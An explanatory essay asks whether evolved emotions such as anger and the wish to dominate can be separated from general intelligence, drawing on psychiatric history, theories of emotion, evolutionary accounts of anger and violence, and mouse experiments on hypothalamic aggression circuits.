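# Evolved emotion, anti-social motives and intelligence: can they be separated?

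## The claim, its terms and how it could be tested

Psychologists, psychiatrists and philosophers have long asked whether a mind could keep its general ability to learn and reason while lacking the anger, jealousy and appetite for power that human beings seem to have inherited from their evolutionary past. The usual claim that it could has two parts. The first is that a very long evolution shaped emotions such as anger and jealousy, built them deeply into behaviour, and so gave people many of their motives for harming each other. The second is that general cognitive capacity could exist without those emotions. People make this second claim about human beings and, more recently, about machines, which did not evolve.

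Evidence for one part of the claim gives little support to the other. Anger could be entirely an evolved adaptation, and human intelligence could still depend on it or on something that comes with it. Intelligence might also work well without anger even if anger were something every child had to learn.

### Terms

An emotion is a coordinated change in a creature's body, attention and readiness to act, set off by something important to it. When a car nearly hits a cyclist, his heart pounds, his eyes fix on the driver and he leans forward to shout, all within a second or two. The feeling of rage is only one part of this. Psychologists do not agree on a definition of emotion. Some count the appraisal (the rapid judgement that the driver has done something dangerous or insulting) as part of the emotion itself. On that view, no emotion is wholly separate from thinking, and an experiment could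 at most separate the rest of the emotion from the rest of thought.

Motivation is whatever sets a creature's goals and how much effort it will put into them. A student's wish to pass an exam is a motivation, and its strength determines whether she revises for two hours or twenty. She need not be emotional while she revises.

Cognitive capacity is the ability to learn, remember, reason and solve problems across many kinds of task. Someone with a lot of it quickly picks up the rules of a new card game and also makes sense of an unfamiliar tax form. Psychologists usually measure it by IQ or by a battery of tests. They sometimes call the thinking that most of these tests measure "cold" cognition, and call thinking about emotional material, such as faces, rewards and unfair offers, "hot" cognition.

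Bland, Roiser and colleagues (2016) gave *EMOTICOM*, a battery of hot tasks, to 200 healthy adults aged 18 to 50. Scores did not correlate strongly with IQ, which is mild support for the claim that emotion and intelligence can be separated. The support is limited because the volunteers all had working emotions, and because the tasks measure how well a person handles emotional material rather than how angry or jealous that person tends to be. The researchers also expected the tasks to fall into four groups (emotion processing, motivation, impulsivity and social cognition), but their statistical analysis found eleven. "Emotion" therefore probably covers a number of functions, and a patient could lose some of them and keep others.

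An anti-social motive is one whose satisfaction involves harming, exploiting or dominating others, such as wanting to see a colleague humiliated in front of the manager. Wanting the same promotion as a colleague does not qualify, because the colleague's disappointment is not part of the goal. Pro-social motives, such as wanting a friend to recover from an illness, aim at someone else's good. Anger can serve either kind of motive, since people also get angry on behalf of strangers.

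Reactive aggression is an angry or fearful response to provocation or threat, as when a man in a queue shoves back someone who shoved him. Proactive aggression is planned to achieve some goal, often with little arousal. A mugger who picks a quiet street and a frail victim is an example. Some researchers doubt that the distinction is much use in practice, since most violence has mixed motives. For example, a man who is furious with his former business partner may spend three weeks calmly planning how to ruin him.

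### Four questions

The claim about intelligence is really several claims, and they need different evidence.

1. Can motives vary while cognitive capacity stays fixed?
2. Does cognitive capacity survive the loss of emotion?
3. Can anti-social motives go while pro-social ones remain?
4. Does anti-social conduct end when the emotions behind it are gone?

Two brothers can have the same IQ even if one loses his temper every week and the other hardly ever does, so motives can vary while capacity stays fixed. But the calm brother still has emotions. He worries about deadlines and enjoys getting a calculation to come out, and these feelings may be part of why he thinks well, so we can't tell from his case how he would reason if he felt nothing. Whatever lowered his anger may also have made him slow to stand up for a friend, which would be a loss. Nor does his calm rule out anti-social behaviour,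 since he may cheat on his expenses every month without feeling ill will towards anybody.

### What a dissociation can show

Much of the relevant evidence consists of dissociations, cases in which a person has lost one function and kept another. Suppose that after a stroke a woman can no longer recognise an angry face but does mental arithmetic as well as ever. This is a single dissociation. It could mean that the two abilities depend on different mechanisms, or recognising faces may be the harder task, which fails first under any kind of damage.

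A double dissociation adds a second patient with the reverse pattern, who reads faces normally but can no longer do sums. Difficulty alone cannot explain both patients, since faces would have to be harder than sums for one and easier for the other. The two abilities must then depend on at least partly different processes, though they may still share many. Researchers sometimes use the term more loosely. Bland and colleagues mention a possible double dissociation between depression, in which patients tend to remember negative material, and schizophrenia, in which they have trouble remembering positive material. If that contrast holds, it separates two kinds of emotional memory, but it does not show whether memory itself needs emotion.

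For the claim about intelligence, half of the double dissociation is easy to find, because many people with advanced dementia have lost most of their reasoning but still show fear, anger and affection. It is harder to find people with little emotion and an intact intellect.

Even a clean case of that kind would be limited evidence if the person lost her emotions as an adult. Her reasoning would have developed over twenty years in which curiosity kept her working at puzzles and fear of failure helped her get through examinations. Her case would show that an adult's ability to reason can work without emotion, at least for a time, but not whether it could have developed without emotion. Similarly, a woman who goes deaf at forty usually keeps speaking, but a child deaf from birth does not pick up spoken language by listening. To learn whether intelligence can develop without emotion, researchers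 would need to study people who lacked emotion from early childhood. Such people are rare, and their cases are hard to interpret because whatever removed the emotion so early may also have harmed the intellect directly.

### From Pinel to Kraepelin

Physicians described apparent dissociations of this sort long before they used that word. In the eighteenth century many followed the philosopher John Locke, who held that mad people reason correctly from false premises, so madness was fundamentally a mistake of belief. Philippe Pinel, physician at the Bicêtre asylum in Paris, began from Locke's view and was surprised to find patients who did not fit it. Jones (2017), in *Moral insanity and psychological disorder*, recounts that Pinel's 1801 treatise distinguished *manie sans délire*, or mania without delusion, in which the understanding showed no change but the patient had a blind propensity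 to violence.

One of Pinel's patients was the only son of an indulgent mother. He killed any dog or horse that annoyed him and brawled at every fête he attended. When calm, he had sound judgement, ran a large estate competently and was known for his kindness. Eventually he threw a woman who had insulted him into a well, and a court sent him to Bicêtre for life. Another patient, a mechanic, had attacks in which he wanted to kill whoever was nearest. When one came on at home, he warned his wife to run. Both men had violent impulses but could still reason, and the mechanic still felt tenderness towards his wife even when he had the impulse to kill. If anything, both men had too much emotion rather than too little.

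The English physician James Cowles Prichard (1835) widened the category in *A Treatise on Insanity and Other Disorders of the Mind*. He defined "moral insanity" as a morbid perversion of the feelings, temper and habits "without any remarkable disorder or defect of the intellect". The word "moral" misleads modern readers because, as Jones explains, it then referred to the psychological and emotional side of life as well as to ethics. Prichard had at first doubted Pinel's cases because all of them were cases of rage. In his own account, the most common forms were excitement and melancholy dejection, and unprovoked anger and malice were only one form among others. Moral insanity therefore included much that a doctor today would diagnose as mania or depression. Historians often treat it as an ancestor of modern psychopathy research, which covers only a small part of what Prichard described.

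One of Prichard's examples bears on whether harmful conduct requires hostile emotion. A youth in the York asylum was cheerful and good-tempered, and showed no defect of understanding under long observation. He committed every kind of mischief he could, and once escaped and went to Bishopthorpe Palace meaning to set it on fire. Prichard classed him with patients who do harm without feeling malevolence. The evidence is a single anecdote that Prichard got second-hand from the asylum's physician.

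A reviewer of *A Treatise on Insanity, and Other Disorders of the Mind* (1835) soon objected in the *Medico-Chirurgical Review* that Prichard's definition would fit "nine-tenths of society", though he granted that the patients Prichard described were much more seriously ill. Prichard conceded that in one sense his patients' intellects were unsound, because strong feeling distorts anyone's judgement. The first practical intelligence tests were some seventy years away, and an "unimpaired" intellect meant that the patient argued well and, in some cases, managed his property.

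The early psychiatrists also had an interest in the outcome. Jones argues that they stood to gain standing in the criminal courts from a hidden insanity that only experts could see. At the trial of Edward Oxford, who fired pistols at Queen Victoria in 1840, the medical witnesses drew on Prichard's idea, and the court found Oxford insane. But the most important of those witnesses, John Conolly, said Oxford had "a total inability to reason", which does not fit Prichard's idea of disordered feeling in a sound intellect.

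In 1899, the German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin divided severe mental illness into two kinds, mainly by its course, as *120th Anniversary of the Kraepelinian Dichotomy of Psychiatric Disorders* (Rybakowski, 2019) describes. This division still organises the subject. Dementia praecox, which the Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler later renamed schizophrenia, was chronic and brought cognitive deterioration. Manic-depressive insanity came in episodes and largely spared the intellect.

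From about a thousand cases, Kraepelin concluded in *Dementia Praecox and Paraphrenia* that dementia praecox, despite its name ("premature dementia"), mainly damaged emotion and will and affected intellectual work much less. He noted that memory and trained skill sometimes survived surprisingly well in patients whose personality had disintegrated. This is close to the dissociation that the claim requires, but he added that what survived was mainly what the patient had learned before falling ill, and that it decayed sooner or later through disuse unless some outside stimulus kept the patient practising. On his account, a person with no inner drive can keep an ability for a while but does not maintain or add to it unaided. He left open whether the illness also injured the intellect directly.

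*Criticisms of Kraepelin's Psychiatric Nosology* collects objections from Kraepelin's lifetime that the two categories were too broad and too mixed, and that it was a mistake to classify by course when the same disease can be brief in one patient and chronic in another. By 1920 Kraepelin himself was writing that "we cannot distinguish satisfactorily between these two illnesses" (quoted in *Is schizophrenia disappearing?*). Later data partly support him. Rybakowski cites a rating of 762 patients with psychotic disorders in which 45% fell between typical schizophrenia and typical bipolar disorder, and concludes that the division is still partly valid. An average for "patients with schizophrenia" therefore covers people who may differ greatly in what they have lost.

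### Affective illness, psychotic illness and overlapping scores

The modern terms descend from Kraepelin's. Affective illnesses mainly disturb mood. They are chiefly major depression and bipolar disorder, in which periods of depression alternate with periods of abnormally high or irritable mood. Psychotic illnesses, chiefly schizophrenia, involve delusions, hallucinations or disorganised thought. The groups overlap, since a severely depressed man may also become psychotic, for example by developing the delusion that he has committed a terrible crime. These illnesses provide the main test of the claim because they disrupt emotion in very many people, who can take the same cognitive tests as everybody else. The test is imperfect because the illnesses often intensify or misdirect emotion, whereas a proper test would require emotion to be absent.

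Researchers usually report the results as a gap between group averages, in standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average, and on an IQ test one SD is 15 points. Suppose healthy people average 100 and patients average 85, a gap of one SD, and both groups' scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread. A score of 100 is then one SD above the patients' average. In a normal distribution, about 16% of people score above that point, so about 16% of patients score above the healthy average, compared with 50% of healthy people.

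If the gap is *d* standard deviations (SDs), the share of patients above the healthy average is 1 − Φ(*d*), where Φ(*d*) is the proportion of a normal distribution below *d*. That share is about 31% for a gap of half an SD and about 7% for a gap of one and a half SDs.

Many patients can therefore do well even when the average deficit is large. The illness may still have impaired them. A woman who scores 105 after falling ill may have scored 120 before, and only a comparison with her earlier results, or a good estimate of them, would reveal the loss.

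Low scores can mislead in the opposite direction. Kraepelin reports experiments in which patients with dementia praecox had to name letters they had just seen. Many kept repeating the same arbitrary series or recited stretches of the alphabet. He thought that they could not make the effort to retain and reproduce what they saw, and said whatever came to mind. If he was right, their poor scores came partly from a lack of motivation, which the test alone could not have distinguished from a lack of ability.

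## What evolutionary theory says about anger, dominance and revenge

The oldest parts of human anger took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Vertebrates appeared roughly 500 million years ago, and fish, lizards and people all have brain circuits for escaping danger, attacking and pursuing rewards. Mammals have existed for a little over 200 million years, and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000 years.

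Resentment must be much newer than the circuits for attack. A woman who resents a colleague for taking credit for her work has to remember who did it, work out what the colleague knew and imagine what their manager now thinks of them both. A lizard that bites a rival does none of this. Human anger may still use the old circuits, just as speech uses a tongue that first evolved for eating. Theorists disagree about how much of an emotion comes from such circuits and how much from later additions or learning.

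### Inherited systems, survival circuits and learned concepts

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp (1943–2017) thought that the inherited part was large. *Affect before diagnosis* recounts that he spent nearly five decades mapping emotion in animals' brains by damaging small areas, stimulating them electrically, giving drugs and measuring brain chemicals. He concluded that mammals share a set of emotional systems below the cortex, the outer layer of the brain on which most reasoning depends. He believed that the feelings these systems produce do not come from thought.

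Panksepp counted at least seven emotional systems and wrote their names in capitals. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* describes SEEKING as the urge to explore for resources and RAGE as the urge to compete for and defend them. FEAR drives escape from danger, and LUST drives mating. CARE makes animals nurture their young, PANIC is the distress of separation, and PLAY is the wrestling and chasing through which young animals bond and learn social limits. According to *Trauma, personality structure and psychopathology*, SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR and LUST have reptilian roots, while CARE, PANIC and PLAY evolved with the mammals.

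Revenge, jealousy and the wish to dominate are not on the list. *The Role of Nature and Nurture for Individual Differences* suggests that PLAY helps the young learn about hierarchies, including how to cope with losing, and so prepares them for dominance later. If so, the wish to dominate is partly learned, although it draws on inherited systems.

Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist at New York University, accepts that the old circuits exist but denies that they are emotions. According to *Understanding Emotions*, he used to write of a "fear system" centred on the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, but later called the term a mistake. LeDoux (2022) argues in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* that people inherited a defensive survival circuit, which detects threats and starts defensive behaviour and bodily changes. The ability to detect and respond to danger may be older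 than nervous systems. He uses "fear" to mean the conscious feeling, which he thinks cognitive circuits in the cortex produce. His argument is about fear, but one could also apply it to anger, distinguishing an ancient circuit for attack from a much younger feeling of rage.

LeDoux relies on what people can report. An experimenter can flash a threatening picture so briefly that the viewer denies seeing it, and then check whether the body reacts anyway. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* objects that if verbal report is the gold standard, nobody can show that an animal, a baby or an adult who has lost the ability to speak has any emotion. Part of the dispute is about what "emotion" means. By the definition given earlier, a survival circuit already produces most of an emotion. The remaining question is whether a rat feels anything when it attacks, which a rat cannot report.

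The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett doubts that there are separate inherited emotions. She argues in *Using the theory of constructed emotion* that the brain always has some general affective state, which is more or less pleasant and more or less aroused. The brain produces a particular emotion by interpreting that state with concepts learned from past experience and from other people. Two employees waiting outside a manager's office may have the same pounding heart and unpleasant agitation. One thinks she has been cheated out of a bonus and is angry, while the other expects to lose his job and is afraid.

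Barrett's main evidence is that decades of scanning and measurement have not revealed a distinctive pattern in the brain or body for each emotion. *Using the theory of constructed emotion* also cites contrary work by Vytal and Hamann. There is less positive evidence for Barrett's theory. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning* points out that little is known about how a brain would construct an emotion, so supporters have relied on studies of emotion words. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* adds that Barrett overemphasizes signals from inside the body and leaves out rewards and punishers, which give emotions their power over action.

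Some findings count against the view that anger is purely learned. *The grammar of anger* (Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which children blind from birth made normal angry faces, which they could not have copied. Babies make a functional anger face at six months. Barrett could reply that an inborn facial movement is not yet anger. The stimulation experiments are stronger evidence for Panksepp's view, since *Affective Neuroscience Personality Scale (ANPS) in Children with Internalizing Disorders* reports that applying a current to each system in animals produces a distinct emotion. This need not contradict the failure to find patterns in human brain scans, because a scan records a whole episode of anger, including the memories and words that come with it, and could easily miss a small site deep in the brain that is common to all such episodes.

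The three views have different implications for removing an emotion. If Panksepp is right, a drug could in principle silence RAGE without impairing CARE or reasoning. Silencing SEEKING would do more damage, because an animal that never explores learns very little.

If LeDoux is right, the feeling of anger and the brain circuit that drives attack are two separate things, and removing one might leave the other. The feeling would also be hard to remove without affecting other thinking, because both depend on the same kind of cortical circuit.

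If Barrett is right, the brain has no anger circuit that could be turned off. A child who never learned the concept of anger might never be angry in the usual sense, but she would still have agitated, unpleasant states and might hit people during them. An adult could not lose the general ability to construct emotions without losing much of the ability to use concepts, so emotion and intelligence would be difficult to separate.

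### Anger as a bid for better treatment

A theory of what anger is for has to explain why people get angry about one loss but not another of the same size. *Formidability and the logic of human anger* (Sell, Tooby and Cosmides, 2009) proposes the recalibrational theory, which holds that anger evolved as a way of bargaining.

It starts from how people decide whether to help. Each person places some weight, *w*, on the welfare of everyone he deals with, where his own welfare has a weight of 1. Righi and Silva Júnior (2025), in *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, give the rule. A person accepts a cost *c* to give somebody else a benefit *b* when

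*w* × *b* > *c*

Suppose Tom could drive Anna to the airport. The trip would take 30 units of his time and effort (*c*) and be worth 80 to her (*b*). If his *w* for Anna is 0.5, then *w* × *b* is 40, which is more than 30, so he drives her. If his *w* is 0.2, the product is only 16, so he doesn't. He drives her only if *w* is greater than *c*/*b*, which is 30/80, or 0.375. Anna can't do much about how long the drive takes, but she can try to increase the weight Tom gives her interests. Her anger is an attempt to raise his *w* above 0.375.

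The same weight determines when someone will harm you. Someone who can gain *B* by imposing a cost *C* on you will do it if *B* > *w* × *C*, so if he does it, you can infer that his *w* for you is below *B*/*C*. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Anger*, a page from the institute where the theory was developed, gives the example of a ruined silk scarf. Suppose the scarf is worth 60 to its owner. If a friend ruined it by using it as a tourniquet to stop her child bleeding to death, she gained so much that she could value the owner's welfare as highly as her own and still have done it. If she used it to wipe ketchup off her face because the napkins were out of reach, she gained perhaps 1, so her *w* is below 1/60. The owner loses the same scarf in both cases, but is likely to be angry only in the second.

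According to Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, a person gets angry when someone's behaviour shows that he gives her welfare less weight than she feels entitled to. The angry person confronts the offender and demands to know why he did it. She may threaten to stop helping him or, if they have no friendship to lose, to hurt him. Most anger does not lead to violence. When it does, the violence usually begins with signals such as shouting or a raised fist, stops if the other person backs down, and gets worse if he retaliates.

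A sincere apology often ends a quarrel even without compensation. We would expect this if the purpose of anger were to change how the offender treats the angry person in future, but not if it were to recover the loss.

Dominance fits the same scheme. People give more weight to the welfare of relatives, friends and useful allies, and also to the welfare of anyone powerful enough to hurt them. Classmates who hand over their lunch money to a bully are giving his welfare a high weight, although none of them likes him.

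Revenge requires more than selfishness, because a selfish person's *w* is low but still positive. Sell, Sznycer and colleagues allow *w* to be negative towards enemies and competitors, which produces malice. If Tom's *w* for a rival is −0.5, doing the rival 80 units of harm (a *b* of −80) gives *w* × *b* = 40, so Tom will accept a loss of 30 to do it. This matches the earlier definition of an anti-social motive, because the rival's loss is part of what Tom wants.

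On the bargaining theory, a person can be angry without wishing the offender harm. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum disagrees. In a passage that *The Moral Psychological Justification of Anger* quotes, she holds that the concept of anger includes a wish for things to go badly for the offender, as payback. If she is right, everyone who gets angry has an anti-social motive to some degree. The fact that apologies can calm anger counts against her view, since an apology need not do the offender any material harm. But apologising is also slightly humiliating, and some angry people may want the offender to be humiliated.

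A desire for revenge could have evolved too, because people are less likely to cheat someone known to retaliate. The bargaining theory explains revenge less easily when there is no future relationship to improve and nobody is watching.

### The evidence for the bargaining theory

If anger is a form of bargaining, people with more bargaining power should use it more. Sell, Tooby and Cosmides tested this and related predictions in the 2009 study. *Explaining the sex difference in depression* reports that, among the American college students studied, men with more upper-body strength were more prone to anger, had been in more fights, felt entitled to better treatment and said they won more of their conflicts. They also had more faith in the use of force, both in personal disputes and in politics. Among women, strength did not predict these outcomes, but physical attractiveness predicted all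 of them except a history of fighting. The theorists had expected this because they reasoned that attractive women had more benefits to offer or withhold.

In UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Study Links Strength and Beauty to Anger, Pro-War Attitudes*, Sell concedes that strong men could simply have learned that anger works for them in personal disputes. He and his colleagues put more weight on the link between men's strength and support for military force, because an American man's strength has no bearing on whether an invasion succeeds. In a small ancestral band, one man's strength could have affected which side won, and they infer that the mind still works as if it did.

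That inference is shaky. A man who has got his way by force since school might come to believe in force generally, for countries as well as for himself, without any inherited rule. Men who admire force may also be more likely to lift weights. Several of the measures were self-reports, and a confident woman might rate both her looks and her success in arguments highly. A study of the Aka, a hunter-gatherer people, avoids some of these problems by using peer ratings. Stronger people had a reputation for being angrier, and people with a reputation for anger also had a reputation for violence.

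The 2017 work tested the mechanism more directly, with 23 experiments in the United States, Australia, Turkey, Romania, India and among the Shuar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Participants read short stories and judged how angry someone would be. They expected more anger when the harm to the victim was large, when the offender had gained little, and when he knew whom he was harming. The effect of the offender's gain is the most informative result because it is the opposite of what equity theory predicts. On that theory, people get angry at unfair distributions, so they should be angrier when the offender gains more.

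Righi and Silva Júnior repeated the experiments with 225 Brazilians and found the same pattern, with moderate to large effects. They also measured narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a manipulative, calculating style). Of these, only narcissism predicted stronger anger, and only when the offender had singled out the victim. This is some evidence that having an anti-social personality is different from being quick to anger, but three-quarters of the participants were women and all were reacting to stories.

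None of this shows that natural selection built the mechanism. Conflicts of interest occur in every society, so people everywhere could learn from experience that a friend who hurts them for a trivial gain doesn't care much about them. The experiments support the theory's account of what makes people angry more strongly than its account of where anger came from.

### Lethal violence across mammals

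Another approach is to compare how often different species kill their own kind. Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, collected causes of death for 1,024 mammal species from 137 families and calculated the percentage of each species' deaths caused by its own members. They counted every kind of killing, including infanticide, cannibalism and fights between groups, as well as war, murder and execution in humans. Almost 40% of the species had at least one recorded killing. On average, these killings accounted for about 0.3% of a species' deaths.

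They then asked whether related species had similar rates of lethal violence. The usual measure is λ, which is 0 if relatives are no more alike than species picked at random, and 1 if they are as similar as expected when a trait drifts gradually along the branches of the family tree. For lethal violence, λ was above 0.60 but significantly below 1. Ancestry therefore matters, but rates can still change between close relatives. For example, chimpanzees kill each other far more often than bonobos do.

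Because related species have similar rates of killing their own kind, the researchers could estimate a species' rate from its position in the evolutionary tree. They estimated that such killings caused 2.0% of human deaths, six or seven times the mammalian average, and 1.8% of deaths in the ancestor of the apes. Species that live in groups and defend territories had higher rates. Humans do both, but including those traits only raised the human estimate from 1.9% to 2.1%. Meerkats cooperate closely, yet Why Evolution Is True's *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016) reports that they had the highest rate in the data, with over 19% killed by other meerkats.

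Gómez and colleagues compared the estimate with records from more than 600 human populations. Rates of lethal violence were close to 2% in prehistoric bands and tribes, well above that in chiefdoms and most historical periods, and below it in state societies. Rates fell markedly in the modern age. The researchers treat the historical figures with caution because many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone and battlefield sites can inflate the count, but their checks suggested that neither problem explains the pattern.

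If the decline is real, killing became rarer within a few centuries, too short a time for human emotions to have evolved much. This suggests that harm can decrease while the emotions behind it remain. Gómez told Popular Science, in *How Humans Evolved To Hurt Each Other*, that people can change the level of violence by changing their social environment, however violent they were to begin with.

Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, argue against counting all kinds of killing together. They gathered data on 100 group-living primate species, including humans. Infanticide occurred in 65% of them, killing adults of other groups in 22%, and killing adults of the same group in 19%. The three kinds of killing tended to evolve together (moderate correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5). Mild aggression, such as chases and harmless bites, had only weak and uncertain links with killing.

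The objection weakens any argument from the 2% figure to human anger. A male monkey that kills an infant may be removing a rival's offspring, which has little in common with a bar fight. Even if the 2% figure is correct, it measures only deaths, so it can't tell us what motivated the killers.

### Less hot-headed, but no less calculating

Richard Wrangham, a primatologist at Harvard, argued in 2018 that human evolution lowered reactive aggression but not proactive aggression. People rarely come to blows with strangers on a packed train, but they do plan ambushes and executions. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, proposes that selection against reactive aggression has been stronger in our species over the last 300,000 years than it was in other species of *Homo*. He calls this self-domestication because the changes in our anatomy resemble those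 in domesticated mammals. Kimbrough, Myers and Robson (2021), in *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication*, list these changes as a lighter body, a shorter face, smaller teeth, less difference between the sexes and a smaller braincase.

Wrangham's explanation is planned killing. A violent man who terrorised his band was hard to defeat in a fight, but the others could secretly agree to kill him together. Over thousands of generations, men with violent tempers would have left fewer children. *Honor in the Wild* describes self-control as the ability that let people hold back when provoked, and also wait, coordinate and attack when it suited them.

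If Wrangham is right, evolution has already done something like separating anger from intelligence, by reducing anger in a highly intelligent species. People would have brawled less as a result, but kept the ability to kill in cold blood and probably become better at it. Majolo and colleagues note that killing an adult is easier for animals that can cooperate and plan ahead. Intelligence would then help make planned violence possible.

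For most of the twentieth century, biologists often dismissed the idea that humans domesticated themselves. According to *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, nobody had clear criteria for calling humans domesticated or a mechanism that could have caused it, and the idea seemed impossible to test. The paper argues that recent work has solved many of these problems.

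Wrangham himself reviews nine leading explanations of why aggressive men might have left fewer descendants, including female choice of gentler mates and competition between groups, and bones alone are unlikely to show which is right. Teeth and faces may have shrunk for reasons unrelated to temperament, such as softer food. Breeding experiments on foxes test the link between tameness and anatomy in animals, but no one can repeat them on early humans. The argument also requires reactive and proactive aggression to be distinct enough for selection to reduce one without reducing the other. A planned execution may have involved both, since the executioners may well have been furious with the man they killed.

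### Guilt, sympathy and gratitude

Evolutionary explanations cover emotions that support social relationships as well as those that cause trouble. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1971 that gratitude, sympathy and guilt evolved alongside anger at cheats, because all of them regulate the exchange of favours. Mammals inherit Panksepp's CARE and PANIC systems just as they inherit RAGE. Righi and Silva Júnior describe gratitude as an adaptation that strengthens cooperative relationships.

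Gratitude, guilt and sympathy each raise the weight a person puts on someone else's welfare. Suppose Anna's *w* for Tom is 0.3, so that she would give up as much as 24 of her own welfare for him to gain 80. Then she learns that he once drove through the night to help her brother. Gratitude raises her *w* to 0.5, and she would now give up as much as 40. Guilt raises a person's weight for someone he realises he has treated worse than she deserved. It can have the same effect on him as her anger would, before she has even complained. Sympathy raises the weight for somebody in trouble, when a little help may be worth a great deal to him.

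Sell, Sznycer and colleagues describe a system that responds to cues of kinship, such as seeing one's mother care for a newborn or living with another child for years, by raising the weight a person gives to that child's welfare. Natural selection favours this because siblings share genes.

The evolutionary explanations of guilt and gratitude have the same weakness as the one for anger. It is much easier to describe how an emotion would have been useful than to show that it evolved for that reason. But anyone who accepts the explanation of anger and revenge has little reason to reject the ones for guilt and gratitude, and so can't treat evolved emotion only as a source of harm.

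Removing all of it would therefore be risky. Someone whose *w* was zero for everybody would bear no malice, but he would never give up anything to help or hurt anyone, and he would harm people whenever he gained by it, unless something else stopped him, such as fear of punishment or a moral principle. It would be better to remove only the negative weights. The theory does not rule this out, but it gives no reason to think that the brain handles negative and positive weights separately.

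Removing only anger would leave guilt and gratitude in place, but it might harm the person's friendships. Tooby argues that anger evolved to play a central part in cooperative relationships as well as in violence. If Anna could never get angry, she would have one less way to make Tom stop leaving her to take the bus.

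## Animal experiments that switch aggression on or breed it out

Researchers can't remove a person's anger and watch what else disappears, but they have come closer with animals. They have switched attack on and off in individual animals by acting on a tiny part of the brain, and have bred fear and aggression out of a whole population.

### Switching attack on and off

In the 1920s the Swiss physiologist Walter Hess began implanting fine wires in the brains of cats. Once a cat had recovered and was moving freely, he passed a weak current into its hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that helps control hunger and body temperature. Stimulating some sites made a placid cat flatten its ears, hiss, bristle and strike at whoever was nearest. According to *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, later experimenters produced aggression in the same way in other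 animals, including rats, chickens and monkeys.

*Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* points out that an electrode's current excites nerve fibres passing through the site as well as the cells there, so the experimenter can't be sure which cells caused the attack.

Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011), in *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, used light to solve this problem. They injected viruses into one side of a male mouse's brain, aiming at the VMHvl (the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus), which is less than a millimetre long. The viruses gave cells there a gene for a light-sensitive protein. Blue light sent down an optical fibre then made those cells fire, but not nerve fibres from elsewhere, which lacked the protein.

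If the mouse was alone in its cage, the light had little effect, apart from sometimes making it explore more. If another animal was there, the mouse often attacked within four or five seconds, typically by biting the other's back. Male mice rarely attack females or castrated males, but most did when the light was on. Some also attacked an inflated glove.

| Target | Males that attacked under the light |
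|---|---|
| Female or castrated male | 11 of 16 |
| Anaesthetised mouse lying still | 6 of 10 |
| Anaesthetised mouse that the experimenter moved | all |
| Inflated glove lying still | 2 of 8 |
| Inflated glove that the experimenter moved | 6 of 8 |

Nine of the 11 males that attacked a live mouse did so again in a second test one to six days later. Eight control mice, which had little or none of the light-sensitive protein, did not react to the light. When neighbouring parts of the ventromedial hypothalamus had at least as much of the protein as the VMHvl, the mice froze or fled instead of attacking.

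A glove does not smell like a rival, so the light probably did more than make the mouse mistake a female for a male. Lin and colleagues infer that the cells contribute to the drive to attack. But the mice needed a target, and they were more likely to attack one that moved. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, a 2026 review, concludes that the corresponding cells in flies mainly change how readily outside events set off aggression, and that the same is probably true in vertebrates.

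Other motives could block the attack. Before mating began, the light set off an attack on the female in over 80% of trials. During intercourse, the same light often failed to set off an attack, although light four times as strong still did so in five of seven males. After ejaculation, attacks became as frequent as they had been before mating.

The researchers then tested whether ordinary fighting depends on these cells. They gave 33 males a gene for a channel that stops cells from firing when the drug ivermectin is present. A day after an injection of the drug, the males took longer to start fighting and fought for less time, and a quarter never attacked. Eight days later their aggression had returned, and a second injection reduced it again.

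The treated mice fought less, but they balanced on a rotating rod as well as before and mounted females as usual, so weakness or drowsiness does not explain the change. The experiment included no test of learning or memory. Learning may well have survived, since the researchers silenced such a small area, but that is a guess. They silenced the cells only in adults and only for days, so even a learning test could not have shown whether learning develops normally without those cells.

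### An aggressive state that outlasts the attack

Lin and colleagues also recorded from 104 VMHvl cells. Of the 43 that fired more when another male was present, only five fired exclusively during attack. This is puzzling if the VMHvl causes attacks. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (2023), Nair, Karigo and colleagues looked for an explanation in the combined activity of many cells.

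They fitted a mathematical model to recordings from six male mice. The model summarised each mouse's data as seven or eight patterns of activity, each of which could grow stronger or weaker over time. Most of the patterns faded quickly, but one lasted much longer than the rest. If a pattern has strength *x*₀ when its input stops, its strength *t* seconds later is

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀e^(−*t*/τ)

where τ is the pattern's time constant. If τ is 5 seconds, less than 1% of the activity remains after half a minute. For the slow pattern, the estimated τ was over 100 seconds, so about three-quarters would remain. A second provocation within that time would add to what was left from the first.

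The slow pattern was weak while a mouse sniffed an intruder, stronger when it mounted him to show dominance, and strongest when it attacked. An attack bout lasted about five seconds, but the period of brain activity in which attacks were likely lasted about 80 seconds. The activity stayed high after the experimenters removed the intruder, then faded over tens of seconds. When they put in a second male 30 to 60 seconds later, the activity jumped and then settled close to its previous level.

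Mathematicians call a system like this a line attractor because it can settle at any point along a line, much as a dimmer switch stays wherever it is set. The mouse's version is leaky, so its level slowly falls. This resembles the way a person can stay snappish for several minutes after an argument, although these recordings come only from mice.

The mice that spent the most time attacking also had the most persistent slow patterns. In 14 animals, the time constant accounted for 77% of the variation in time spent attacking. This is a correlation in a small sample, and fighting more could have changed the cells. Nair and colleagues cite evidence that winning a series of fights strengthens connections in the VMHvl and makes a mouse more aggressive, so experience can change an inherited circuit for attack.

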